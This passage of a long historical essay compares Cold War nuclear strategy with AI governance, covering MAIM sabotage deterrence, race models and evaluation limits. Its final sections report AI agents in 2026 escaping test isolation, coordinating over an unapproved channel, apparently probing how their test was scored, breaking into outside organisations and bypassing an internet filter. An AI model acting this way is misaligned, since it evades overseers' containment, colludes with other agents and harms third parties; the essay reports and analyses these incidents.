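Robert McNamara came from the Ford Motor Company to run the Defense Department in January 1961. He hired several RAND analysts, including the economist Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen, who had worked on the bomber bases. Kaufmann, who had since moved to RAND, became a consultant, and in February he briefed McNamara on a strategy called counterforce. The United States would aim first at the enemy's nuclear forces and leave the cities alone, but hold back enough weapons to destroy those cities later. This would give the enemy a reason to spare American cities.

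McNamara, already appalled by SIOP-62, took up the idea. He presented it secretly to the NATO allies in Athens in May 1962 and publicly at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June, in speeches that Kaufmann helped write. The next war plan, which took effect that summer, gave the president more choice about which kinds of targets to attack.

The public doctrine did not last. The allies disliked it, partly because McNamara had used the same speech to disparage small national nuclear forces such as France's. Soviet writers took it for a plan to strike first. Their fear was reasonable, because missiles aimed at other missiles are most effective before those missiles are launched, and counterforce therefore threatened crisis stability.

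There was also no limit to what counterforce might cost. If it takes four weapons to be nearly sure of destroying one target, then every new Soviet missile is an argument for four more American ones, and the Air Force used the doctrine in just this way. By 1964 McNamara preferred a standard called "assured destruction", the ability to inflict a fixed amount of damage after absorbing a Soviet attack. The amount varied from year to year, but by the late 1960s it was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith published the calculation behind it in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971):

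| One-megaton warheads reaching their targets | Soviet deaths | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 77% |

Beyond 400 warheads, doubling the force destroys almost no more industry. Brodie had made the same point in 1946 with his list of 92 American cities. This gave McNamara a reason to refuse more missiles, but it was not the basis for the number he bought. David Halberstam, in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), describes a meeting where McNamara agreed that about 450 Minuteman missiles would be as good as the 950 he was requesting. He said 950 was the fewest he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The eventual force was 1,000 missiles.

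The officers who drew up war plans paid less attention to both doctrines. The first plan revised under McNamara remained massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). The Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) shows that a military review in June 1964 still set a 95 per cent damage requirement for the most important targets and included an option meant to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society.

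### Kaplan, Kuklick and Trachtenberg

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), gives the strategists a large role. He interviewed many of them and traced their ideas from RAND reports through briefings into speeches and budgets. Kaufmann's path from an essay to Ann Arbor is good evidence for this view. Influence was no compliment from Kaplan, though. He thought the strategists had built elaborate calculations about a war for which they had almost no data. (Li defends Kaufmann against this charge by arguing that he never really believed in the nuclear exchanges he wrote about and would rather have spent the money on conventional forces.)

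Bruce Kuklick, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, is much less impressed. In *Blind Oracles* (2006) he compares what intellectuals wrote with what presidents did, from the late 1940s to the end of the Vietnam War. According to the university's page on the book, he finds that the most influential figures, such as Kissinger, were those who understood politics, while other brilliant thinkers often played a minor part. Their theories mostly supplied reasons for choices politicians had made on other grounds. The 950 missiles fit this account well. According to a short review in Publishers Weekly, Kuklick reinforces the usual view more than he overturns it.

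Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, read the strategists alongside government records on Germany and NATO. In an essay on the years 1949 to 1954, he showed that American officials worried, without much help from RAND, about losing their nuclear lead and discussed what to do before that happened. In *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966*, he took the strategists' ideas seriously but found a tension between two of them, that all-out war had become absurd and that threatening it could win political disputes. A government could therefore find expert support for either restraint or pressure.

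These historians are partly measuring different things. Kaplan's evidence is strongest on speeches and budgets, Kuklick's on presidential decisions, and Trachtenberg's on diplomacy. But Kuklick's argument has a gap, because a rationale can help decide which policy wins. Limiting missile defences, for example, made little sense to most people until somebody explained why it would be safer. *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End* places most of the strategists' influence in the "mental road maps" that presidents and their advisers carried into confrontations, and much less in the drafting of war plans.

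An idea can also spread for reasons that have little to do with its merits. In *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, Szalai (2014) studied how RAND presented its work on bombers, bases and cities, and concludes that the ideas lasted mainly because they sounded scientific and rational to the people who needed persuading. That is hard to reconcile with the turboprop study of 1950, which was as scientific as anything RAND produced but was rejected by the Air Force.

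### Where expert advice did harm

In the late 1950s official estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. This "missile gap" came largely from intelligence officers who had no photographs of most of the Soviet Union. Many strategists repeated it, and Wohlstetter's "Delicate Balance" made it sound more alarming. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961 the CIA estimated from satellite pictures that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The American build-up continued. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning.

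The gap by then ran the other way, and that was dangerous too. The American Prospect's *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear First Strike for 1963?* (1994) reports that in July 1961 some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected a lead in missiles by late 1963, perhaps big enough for a successful first strike. (The magazine took this as evidence of a plan to carry one out, which is doubtful, since the briefing came from a committee whose main job was to estimate the damage of a war that the Soviets started.)

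According to Kaplan, Rowen and Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, sketched a small first strike during the Berlin crisis that summer. A few dozen bombers would fly in at low altitude and destroy the Soviet nuclear force on the ground, killing fewer than a million people. The plan was humane compared with SIOP-62, but it made starting a nuclear war look like a sensible choice for a president. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, told Kaysen he was crazy. Kennedy did not use the plan, but it is the clearest example of skilled analysis lowering the barrier to war.

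Strategists had less evidence for their confidence that a nuclear war could be kept limited. In 1955 NATO ran an exercise called Carte Blanche in which aircraft "dropped" 335 nuclear bombs, most of them on German soil. An estimated 1.7 million Germans would have died, not counting deaths from fallout. Kissinger still argued for limited nuclear war two years later, though he had largely given up the idea by 1961. Brodie moved the other way, arguing in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1966) that NATO could use a few small weapons with less risk of a wider war than most people feared. In 1983 the Pentagon played a secret war game, Proud Prophet, which Schelling had helped to design. The political scientist Paul Bracken, who took part, recalls that limited strikes in the game led to all-out war and half a billion deaths. Players in a game may be more reckless than leaders in a crisis, but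 Brodie had no better evidence for his optimism.

Schelling's theory of coercion was tested in Vietnam with conventional bombs. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts how John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and a friend and protégé of Schelling's, planned a campaign of measured bombing to send signals to North Vietnam. According to Kaplan, Schelling had told him that if the bombing did not work in about three weeks, it never would. The bombing went on for more than three years, and North Vietnam kept supporting the war in the South. Schelling had underestimated how much the North would endure and how hard governments find it to stop.

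### Green, Brodie and the defenders

In *Deadly logic*, the political scientist Philip Green (1966) made the fullest early case against the strategists as scientists, arguing that they presented political judgments as technical findings. An analyst can calculate how many bombers would survive an attack, but has to assume that an enemy would be willing to launch one, and the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Nor could anyone test the theory, because a year without nuclear war is consistent both with deterrence working and with an enemy who never meant to attack. The *Dissent* essay *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* made similar complaints about Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist who estimated how well a country might recover from nuclear war. It called his analysis non-replicable, meaning that nobody else could repeat it and check the answer.

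Wohlstetter's defence was that good analysts try many assumptions and check whether their advice changes. The study of bomber bases passes that test, except for its warnings of urgency. Betts, in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, adds that governments will make decisions about force whether or not anyone has studied it, and that vague ideas about military power received little "analytical discipline" after 1990. That is a fair reason to have analysts, but a weaker reason to believe them.

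Brodie's article "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?", published in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1971, answered the British strategist Colin Gray, who had argued in the previous issue that RAND's theories had done badly in practice. Brodie conceded much of this. He wrote that many of his colleagues had trained as economists and knew how to compare weapons by cost, but had little feeling for politics or history. Their methods worked when everyone agreed on the goal, but whether Vietnam was worth fighting for was a question about the goal itself. Brodie was generous to his colleagues in writing "we", since he was not an economist and had fallen out with Wohlstetter, but he had also promoted limited war as early as anyone.

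Relying on history could also lead to mistakes. RAND's *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* criticises American advisers in South Vietnam for preparing for another Korea by organising some 140,000 men into large conventional divisions to stop an invasion across the border. Kaufmann had offered Korea as the model of a well-limited war.

A newer criticism concerns the advisers' interests. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson says that the scientists behind arms control looked progressive but ended up protecting existing arrangements and shutting out more radical change. Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *Strange Stability*, notes that many of them were also developing the weapons. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not explain why several of them fought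 against missile defence, which would have brought their laboratories a great deal of work.

### Did mutual vulnerability ever govern American policy?

In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), Gavin challenges the field's central idea, that peace is safest when neither side can escape retaliation. He thinks strategists based it on bad history. They remembered Pearl Harbor as a wholly unexpected attack, although Washington had made demands on Japan that everyone involved knew would probably lead to war. They believed that mobilisation timetables had forced Europe into the First World War, whereas most historians now see a deliberate political process. He also doubts that arms races cause wars, noting that the nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France did not lead to war.

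This damages some of the strategists' conclusions more than others. Gavin is probably right that a nuclear war would have grown out of a political quarrel. But a nuclear Pearl Harbor would still have destroyed the bombers on the ground, even if diplomats had seen the war coming. The case for protecting them depended only on the possibility that the timing of an attack would be a surprise.

His account of the 1970s is harder to answer. If a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, it is unclear why the United States sought a treaty to stop the Soviet missile defence system, which few American experts expected to work, when it could have let Moscow waste its money. The two governments had settled their worst dispute, over Germany and Berlin, in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Relations broke down in the years after the 1972 treaties had supposedly made the balance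 stable. Nixon wanted superiority, and after signing the treaties the United States bought the MX missile, the accurate Trident D-5 for submarines and the Pershing II, all well suited to attacking Soviet forces.

Like Cameron, Gavin traces this to the American promise to defend Western Europe. That promise would have been hard to believe from a president who accepted that Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), by the political scientist Brendan Green, also questions whether American leaders ever accepted vulnerability. Mahnken introduces a discussion of the book in *Book Review Roundtable* under the title "The Gap Between Theory and Practice".

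Those who think the theory mattered can point to the treaty limiting defences and to the ceiling on American missile numbers, which stayed at 1,054 on land and 656 in submarines from 1967. Jervis argued instead that mutual vulnerability was a fact whatever policy governments adopted, and that spending on ways to escape it did not end it. By the 1970s the strategists were also recommending opposite things, so a government could hardly have followed them as a group. Amadae places Schelling among the defenders of assured destruction, and cites Jervis for putting Wohlstetter and Kahn among those who wanted usable options for fighting a nuclear war.

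### What Moscow thought

Soviet officers took up the problem of surprise attack at about the same time as RAND, and their timing depended on Stalin rather than on the difficulty of the subject. Stalin had laid down that a few permanent factors, such as morale and the strength of the home front, decide wars, and that surprise brings only a passing advantage. Nobody could safely disagree until he died in 1953. In 1955 Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov wrote in a military journal that surprise could be decisive in a nuclear war and that Soviet forces must be ready to strike first if an attack was coming. RAND's Herbert Dinerstein described the debate in *War and the Soviet Union* (1959), so American strategists knew early on that Soviet thinking stressed striking first.

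Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet prime minister, said in 1954 that a nuclear war would mean the end of civilisation, and his rivals made him take it back. *Military Strategy* (1962), a textbook edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, treated nuclear war as something the Soviet Union should prepare to win. American specialists later disagreed about how seriously to take such books. In 1977 the historian Richard Pipes wrote that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, drew on Soviet military writings to argue in reply that those leaders had accepted mutual deterrence by the end of the 1960s, though they did not call it that.

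Interviews after the Cold War mostly support Garthoff's account of what Soviet leaders feared. In the study *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), General Andrian Danilevich described a 1972 exercise that assumed an American first strike, which would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and leave the armed forces at a thousandth of their strength. The organisers asked Brezhnev to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale and asked his defence minister more than once whether this was really only an exercise.

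Even a leader who feared nuclear war that much might not accept the American theory of how to avoid one. Soviet officials found the idea that defences could be dangerous bizarre. When they deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, they could say that it met the American criteria for stability, because a missile that moves is hard to destroy. NATO saw it as a new threat and responded with the Pershing II.

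Some of the theory worked without Soviet agreement. If the United States protected its bombers, the Soviet Union had less to gain from attacking them, whether or not Soviet officers had read the theory. Ideas that depended on the other side's interpretation were much more likely to fail. Schelling's plan for Berlin depended on Moscow taking a few nuclear explosions as a signal to bargain. Soviet officers, whose doctrine was to strike before the main attack arrived, might have taken the same explosions as the start of that attack.

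## Is thinking about AI running late in the same way?

Anyone who expects the analysis of AI to come late because the analysis of nuclear weapons did is generalising from one case. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula, shows how little one case can support. Suppose that, before looking at any technology, one thinks every possible rate of late understanding equally likely, from never to always. If understanding then came late for k technologies out of n, the chance that it will come late for the next is

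(k + 1)/(n + 2).

A single late case raises the chance that understanding comes late the next time from one in two to two in three, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 99 per cent. The bomb also wasn't chosen at random, since people remember it for its danger, and it counts as a late case only for some ideas and some starting dates.

### Cyber conflict and recombinant DNA

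Cyber conflict seems to be a second case in which understanding came late. Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND, warned in 1967 that computers shared over communication lines would be hard to secure. In 2011 the political scientist Joseph Nye, a former Pentagon official, wrote in "Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?" that cyber strategists had had about as long to think as nuclear strategists had by 1960, but that their ideas were closer to those of 1950. They had not worked out how attack, defence, deterrence and arms control fitted together. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. Two years later a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and did billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military.

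Theory borrowed from nuclear strategy may even have slowed thinking about cyber conflict. Many early writers asked how to deter cyberattacks by threatening retaliation. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a different approach, reasoning that rivals intrude constantly and at too low a level for such threats to stop them. If that is right, strategists had spent years adapting nuclear deterrence to a problem it didn't fit.

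Biologists moved much faster with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses in 1972. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume them. They matched containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American work, issued rules for its grant holders in June 1976, four years after Berg's experiment.

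The biologists had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on one public funder, and sealed rooms and weakened bacteria were an obvious remedy. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons. The dangers turned out to be smaller than the biologists had feared, so nobody knows how well the rules would have worked against a serious one.

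With two late cases out of three, the formula's answer falls to 60 per cent, which is not much of a forecast. The conditions at Asilomar are more informative. In a 2008 retrospective in *Nature*, Berg advised scientists in public institutions to agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. AI researchers met at Asilomar in January 2017 and drew up 23 principles, but companies already did much of the leading work, and the field had no equivalent of the National Institutes of Health to make the principles conditions for funding.

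### What separates AI from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the first responses to a powerful technology, competition between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. They mostly agree on the main differences between AI and nuclear technology. These include the private ownership, hidden software and speed that Kissinger and Allison stressed, as well as AI's uses across the whole economy. Each affects how fast people can understand AI.

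Brodie could begin with one number, the area that a bomb destroys, but an analyst of a general-purpose technology has no such starting point. Such a technology also blurs the line between weapons and everything else. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), written with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are often the same, so an inspector would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by requiring different hardware.

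In 1946 the government kept the size of the stockpile from Brodie. Today private companies own the AI models and know the most about what those models can do. The companies publish far more than the wartime bomb project did, but they choose what to publish.

Physical weapons have also been easier to check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do something harmful. Some researchers in Hatz's review are more hopeful, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But chips give off no radiation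 for inspectors to detect, and someone who steals a finished model can copy it.

Early works in the review compared AI with the 1940s, while recent ones look to later treaties and inspection agencies. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. RAND had a mild version of this problem when hydrogen bombs made its 1954 advice on parking bombers outdated within two years.

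Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite the differences, because it gives people a vocabulary, helps them learn from approaches that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Hatz may be right, but the review can't show how useful the comparison is, since it covers only authors who had already decided to use it.

### The first statements came decades early

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how it might happen. A machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as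 it told them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered how quickly machines might overtake people, whether the leading project could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, and how well a dangerous system's owners could isolate it. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams that skimp on safety to win a race to build AI. Also that year, a group that included Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, described how a system rewarded for a high score might learn to tamper with the scoring.

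The early warnings about AI came years or decades before the systems they concerned, whereas Brodie's first statement came six months after Hiroshima. The warnings gave later researchers a head start, as Szilard's patent had given him, but for a long time they changed about as little as the patent had. Good and Bostrom could describe a danger in general terms, but they could not say which companies would build the systems, what the systems would run on, or how anyone would recognise the dangerous stage. Governments need to know such things before they can act.

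### Deterrence by sabotage

The most discussed attempt at a strategy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task, could dominate all the others. A rival that saw this coming would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating if necessary through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. Because every state would know this, none would make a bid for dominance.

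Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had proposed part of this in 2023, when he called for an international agreement to halt advanced AI and wrote that the countries that joined should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. MAIM does not require an agreement first.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat is different. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it has happened. Under MAIM, a rival threatens to make an AI project fail before it is finished, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The rival therefore has to know when to act and be able to stop the project.

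A month after the proposal, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) set out seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. Nobody should be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, outsiders must be able to see the crossing, and both sides must know where the line is. The state making the threat must also be able and willing to carry it out. The other state must stand to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line, and its government must take such losses into account.

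MAIM lacks a good red line. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved, a stage he expects to last for months and be visible from outside. But companies approach that line in small steps that each look like ordinary software development. By the time they have clearly crossed it, there may be little time left to respond. MAIM's supporters want states to demand inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would have to make a credible threat about something it can't yet see to get the inspections that would let it see.

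AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives more reasons for doubt. Spies can watch chip purchases and data centre construction, but progress also comes from better methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had needed much less computing power than American ones, which surprised officials in Washington. Many laboratories are working at once, and spying on them to judge their progress looks the same as spying to steal their secrets.

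A small calculation shows why poor observation is dangerous. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is near the threshold this year. Intelligence officers would notice 80 per cent of the time if it was, and would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if it wasn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival really is near the threshold is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%.

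So 70 per cent of alarms would be false. Now let a be the cost of sabotaging the rival, including its likely response, and b the cost of letting it succeed. If sabotage works with probability e, then sabotage is better than waiting when the chance that the rival is near exceeds

a/(e × b).

If a is 20, b is 100 and sabotage always works, the threshold is 20 per cent, so a government should act even on some alarms that are probably false. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and the government should wait on any alarm below that. Better sabotage makes the threat more believable but also makes a mistaken attack more tempting.

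Sabotage may not be good enough to deter anyway. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good copy after an attack. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. If s is the chance that sabotage stops a project for good, V the value of success and C the full cost of trying, including the damage from sabotage, the project is still worth attempting when

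(1 − s) × V > C.

A government that thinks success is worth 20 times the cost will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping it. At 100 times the cost, that chance must be at least 99 per cent. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. Wildeford's conclusion is the title of his piece, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

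Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could turn that impulse into stable deterrence. If they are right about how states will behave, weak observation is a reason to improve observation rather than to abandon deterrence. But MIRI had already asked why no such threats were visible apart from American restrictions on chip exports. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, because outsiders can see both. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

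The dispute also raises an old question about what to protect. Schelling wanted each side's weapons to be safe and its cities exposed. Supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay exposed, but far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. That makes sense if a data centre is like a city, a hostage for its owner's good behaviour. If it is more like a bomber on an open airfield, leaving it exposed invites an early strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take the second view. Like MAIM's supporters, they draw on what kept the Cold War stable, but they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine such resilience with restraint and reassurance on both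 sides.

The first critiques of MAIM appeared about a month after it was proposed, whereas RAND's briefings on bomber bases came seven years after Brodie's chapters. But RAND's team had counted airfields, bombs and minutes of warning. A comparable study of AI would estimate how many data centres a project could lose, how long it would take to restart from a saved copy, and what each kind of protection would cost. MIRI asks some of these questions, but the public debate over MAIM has produced few figures, so for now it is closer to the nuclear debate of 1946 than to that of 1954.

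### RAND returns to the prisoner's dilemma

RAND now has a centre that studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Seventy-five years after Flood and Dresher's experiment at RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) used the same kind of game to model two countries racing to develop AGI. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c. The countries are equally likely to come first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

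Accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, both staying at the baseline pace is also an equilibrium, and they only need to trust each other enough to reach it.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 16. The table shows the first country's expected result with these values when the shared danger is small and when it is large.

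| First country's choice, second country's choice | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate, baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline, accelerate | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerate, accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a danger of 10, even a country that trusts its rival completely accelerates, because 66 is more than 60. With a danger of 30, a country accelerates only if it expects its rival to. Reassurance and inspection can therefore help only in the second case. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments need a shared view of the risk as well as a way to check each other's behaviour.

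They also let the game run over many rounds, with a chance p in each that AGI does not arrive. When countries commit to one pace from the start, staying at the baseline pace together is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is what each earns per round in the meantime if both stay at the baseline pace, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone. With a danger of 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by about 0.7. If the chance is 50 per cent, C must exceed F by 6. Cooperation gets harder as AGI seems to get closer, so an agreement that was possible a few years earlier may no longer be.

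The condition is hard to meet even when AGI looks distant, because it requires acceleration to be less rewarding in the meantime, whereas companies that release better models sooner usually earn more. Threats to retaliate by accelerating later can make it easier to meet. The model's stated limitations include its assumptions that both countries see the same risks and that haste by one country is as dangerous as haste by both.

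Root (2026) is gloomier in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's game, two countries would both grow fastest by cooperating, but if they play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. In both studies, the outcome depends heavily on how dangerous officials believe AGI to be.

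Other researchers question how much the winner would gain. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The rival could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never test the whole plan in advance. If so, RAND's 1950s work on protected forces already answers part of the question about AI, and A is closer to B than MAIM's supporters think. (Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups making biological weapons.) Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon may attack anyway.

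The contributors disagree on whether time helps. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies cut corners to keep up. The contributors also had no common definition of AGI, since the editors left that to each author. As late as August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington research institute CNAS, said that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China had received comparatively little rigorous attention.

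### The tests that ran out

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of mostly computer-based tasks, then estimates how long a task takes those people when a model succeeds at it 50% of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR found in March that its modelling assumptions had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth, which is small compared with the increase between those two models.

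AI models became too good for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The same page warned that METR's current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June METR also described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

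How far ahead test designers need to aim depends on how fast the horizon grows. If it doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

METR estimated that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including the UK AI Security Institute's in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at about four months. If a new set of tasks takes a year to build, the horizon will grow in that time about threefold at the seven-month rate, eightfold at the four-month rate and seventeenfold at the 89-day rate. A test designed around today's best model will then be out of date by the time it is finished.

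"At least 16 hours" is still useful information, but having only a lower bound makes MAIM's red line harder to draw. If evaluators with access to a model can't say how capable it is, a foreign intelligence service has little hope of doing so. RAND's team was in a better position in 1953. It had to guess how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in three years, but it knew what one bomb would do to a parked bomber. AI developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and users may get more out of it after release by combining it with other programs.

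### Escape from a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents, AI models that work through long tasks by themselves, had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

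On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Both main elements of the OpenAI incident were already in the literature. In 2014 Bostrom doubted that anyone could reliably isolate a capable system, and in 2016 Amodei's group described tampering with scores. The fault lay in how a test was set up, as with NORAD's training tape in 1979, but this test reached the live internet. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September another of its agents got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training more broadly, according to the Press Trust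 of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Sagan found the same kinds of mistake recurring in the nuclear forces.

The incident shows a long gap between when a danger is first described and when reliable safeguards are adopted, even at a company whose staff knew the literature. It doesn't show that strategists were late, because no theory of deterrence would have contained the agents.

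### What governments have agreed

The public commitments came quickly after July, though many depend on goodwill. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Three days later Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

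On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). No court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (October 2026).

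The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 but later postponed the duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay was in applying rules that had already been written.

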